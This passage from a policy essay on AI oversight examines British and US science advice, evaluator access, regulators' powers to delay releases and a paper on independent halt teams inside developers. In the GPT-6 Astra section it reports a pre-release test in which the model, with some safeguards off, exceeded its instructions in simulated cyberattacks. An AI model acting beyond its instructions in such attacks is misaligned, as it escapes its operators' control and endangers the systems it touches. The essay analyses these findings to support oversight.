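Officials have continued to deal directly with the companies. When they met the accord's signatories on 3 December, CNA reported, the companies agreed to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. Officials and the companies also repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This scientific judgement may well be correct, but the public heard it from officials and the companies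 that had made the discoveries. A chief scientific adviser with access to the evidence could have checked the assessment and publicly endorsed it.

Other parts of the administration hold the legal power. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department group that organises criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Force. The group's founding memo is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. If the science council warned that a developer's own model was dangerous, the department could not act unless the company had broken an existing law.

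### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, The Next Web reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version. AISI found that, with some safeguards off, the model went beyond its instructions in simulated cyberattacks considerably more often than an earlier OpenAI model had.

AISI's staff had results from the pre-release version, though they may not have finished analysing them by the launch. OpenAI probably knew at least the main finding, because testers normally tell a developer about serious problems. Jade Leung was still both AISI's chief technology officer and Prime Minister Burnham's AI adviser, so she could have known too. It is unclear whether she told him, or whether the GCSA or any minister saw the results before 3 September. OpenAI had also submitted the model to the US government for testing, but those testers would have had their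 own results and not necessarily AISI's.

If AISI had finished a first report on 24 August, ten days before the launch, the rules in force would have made a large difference.

| Rule | What could follow the report | Position on 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | AISI or a minister asks OpenAI to wait or add safeguards | OpenAI decides |
| Duty to publish a reply | The adviser publishes a summary within 30 days, and the minister replies within another 30 | The public knows nothing yet |
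| EU-style alert | A regulator may demand documents and test the model | The regulator is probably waiting for documents |
| Power to stop release | A regulator orders a delay while it checks the finding | The launch waits, if the evidence meets the legal test |

Britain relies more or less on advice alone. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards because of what AISI found, but if it had ignored the finding, no British minister would have had a specific power to hold the model back.

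The duty to publish needs a faster timetable for pre-release tests. The summary would have been due on 23 September, only five days before the press report, and the minister's reply on 23 October, 50 days after the launch. A better rule would require the minister to reply before the release date whenever the adviser delivers a report at least a week ahead. The reply would not bind OpenAI, but a minister who had to state publicly that he had read the report and seen no reason to ask for a delay would probably read it carefully.

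An EU-style alert could also have been too slow. The Commission was still reviewing replies 43 days after its first requests for information. At that speed, a request sent on 25 August would still have been under review on 7 October, more than a month after the launch. Those requests were not urgent and went to dozens of companies, so a single urgent request should take less time. The extent of the Commission's powers before a company puts its model on the European market is also uncertain.

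A regulator could have guaranteed a delay only if it had the power to stop the release, and it isn't obvious that it should have used that power. The tests were simulations with some safeguards turned off, so they showed what the model might do if its safeguards failed. A regulator might reasonably have allowed the launch on condition that OpenAI monitored the model's agents more closely. A delay would also have made customers wait for a better tool to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

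Britain could not simply add a power to stop releases to its present arrangements, under which developers give AISI early access voluntarily. If a test could block a launch, developers would have a strong reason to stop giving that access. The power would therefore have to come with a legal duty to provide the model for testing.

In the Astra case, AISI had evidence but no power to act on it. The June export controls had the opposite weakness, because Howard Lutnick could act against Anthropic's models without having a scientist check the evidence first.

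### Whether advisers change decisions

The missing powers would matter less if ministers usually followed scientific advice. The most direct evidence on whether they do is the UK government's *Chief Scientific Advisers Network in Action* (2025), an account of its own advisers' achievements. The Government Office for Science collected examples from the network and described four in detail.

Two departmental advisers designed and ran a research programme on how Covid-19 spreads at large events, taking it from idea to delivery within four months. The findings helped events to restart. The health department's adviser led efforts to revive clinical research after the pandemic, and the share of trials that kept to their timetable and recruitment targets rose from under 24% in October 2022 to above 79% by July 2023. The police adviser built a system for trying out new technology, which helped to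 win £240 million in the Spring 2024 budget. Scotland's adviser set up a network linking government scientists.

These are useful achievements, but the government chose the examples itself. It also defined impact as a contribution that led to positive change, so cases where ministers ignored good advice could not have qualified. The document does not compare these results with what would have happened without the advisers, and clinical trials would presumably have recovered to some extent anyway as the pandemic eased.

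In all four cases, the advisers succeeded by running or building something. The health adviser also heads the body that funds much of the research, so she could direct money to the problem. In none of the cases did a minister drop a favoured plan because an adviser objected, so they are better evidence that scientists can manage programmes than that ministers listen to them. None of the cases is about AI.

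The cancelled Morpheus procurement is more relevant because the defence adviser had a formal role in the buying process and helped to stop the project. Burnham's response to AISI's November letter shows that advice can also work without a formal role, but he had just seen a cyberattack disrupt a large department.

An American case points the other way. In January 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a statutory panel, approved ten recommendations for the incoming Trump administration. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* reports that they included legal authorisation and more money for the US AI Safety Institute. Some 22 months later the institute, since renamed CAISI, still had no statute of its own and an allocation of $10 million. Advice can take longer than that to have an effect, and Jay Obernolte's bill would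 provide both the authorisation and more money. Even if it passes, it will be hard to tell whether the committee's recommendation made any difference.

Recording the adviser's opinion on every draft submission about AI would also produce better evidence, because researchers could later compare the drafts with the decisions. They would still have to allow for advisers who recommend what they expect the minister to accept, but they would see the cases in which advice failed.

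### Stronger advisers or enforceable powers

Some people conclude from this record that only enforceable powers matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a detailed version of this argument in their October 2026 paper. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt it while there is still time to change the outcome. In their view, being able to warn, audit or publish a report is not enough.

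The paper applies this test to Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has compared the plan with bank supervision, in which officials work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay, and they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. The paper argues that an evaluator who has access without this independence and authority is an auditor rather than a supervisor. It proposes an independent team inside each developer with authority to halt a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. A fund to which all the developers contribute would pay the teams.

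Others make a similar case about governments. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Before the EU's AI Act enforcement powers took effect in August, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use them confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

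The same paper also offers evidence for strengthening advisers instead. The Swiss bank supervisor had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Somebody has to judge when a risk justifies using a power, and a trusted adviser can make it easier for a regulator to take an unpopular decision. Bank supervisors also use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest, by the paper's estimate, so most of their work consists of questions and warnings, much like an adviser's.

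A good counterargument is that banks take regulators' questions seriously because an order may follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a well-known theory of regulation on this point. An adviser can ask the same questions, but a company that dislikes them knows that no further action has to follow.

The advisers' supporters have a stronger argument when they say that laws take time. The paper starts with publication, which a developer can do alone. The company would name the people who can stop a model, and publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also say in advance which checks it must complete before the next step. Contracts that let an outsider stop the company would come later, followed by laws. To show that small measures can grow, the paper lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, and finds that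 almost all began as a single rule. However, small rules that came to nothing are easily forgotten, so they are less likely to be on such a list. Three of the four authors declare an interest, since they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

A small first step can also become an excuse not to take another. According to Crowell & Moring, the White House accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect something similar to happen to their own proposal. They predict that every developer will express support, most will publish something, and investors will assume that the problem is under control.

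The two sides are arguing about different steps. An adviser is well suited to judging a risk and telling the right person, but compelling a developer to answer or stopping a model requires legal power. Giving the adviser that power would make the adviser a regulator, subject to appeals and lawsuits, and in the United States it would make it easier for a president to dismiss the adviser. It would be better to let the adviser formally alert a regulator that can delay a release briefly, perhaps for ten days. The regulator would have to publish its decision and reasons within that time, and the company could appeal against any longer delay.
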